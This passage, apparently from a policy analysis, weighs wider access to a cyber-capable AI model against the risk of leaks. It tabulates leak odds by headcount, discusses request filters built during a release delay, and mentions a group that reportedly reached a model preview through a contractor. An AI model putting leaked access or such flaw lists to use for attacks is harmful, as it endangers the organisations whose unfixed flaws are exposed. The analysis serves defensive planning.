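| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Average time before outsiders have the ability |
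|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 6.4 months |
| 200 | 18% | 6.2 months |
| 2,000 | 86% | 4.0 months |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 1.2 months |

Expanding access from 200 people to 2,000 shortens the lead by about two months and gives ten times as many people the chance to find flaws before attackers do. That may be worthwhile if the new users can repair what they find, but it isn't if they mostly add reports to a queue that volunteers can't clear, as seems to have happened with many of Glasswing's findings. A developer therefore has reason to prefer companies that maintain their own code, or to pay for repairs before giving more people access.

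Delay can also be worthwhile if the developer uses the time to build safeguards. The Russian report says Anthropic originally planned a release for February 2026, and that Amodei said the four-month delay was needed to build protections first. The request filters were ready by June, and because of them a leaked Fable 5 account would be much less useful to an attacker than a leaked Mythos 5 account.

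A developer can also help more defenders without giving each of them direct access to the model. Anthropic does this through Claude Security, and OpenAI does it through approved security firms. Ten thousand organisations could then benefit while only a few hundred people used the unrestricted model directly. But these intermediaries would attract attackers because they would hold lists of many clients' unfixed security flaws. The group that got into Mythos Preview reportedly did so through a contractor, so a developer that relies on outside firms has to check their security as carefully as its own.
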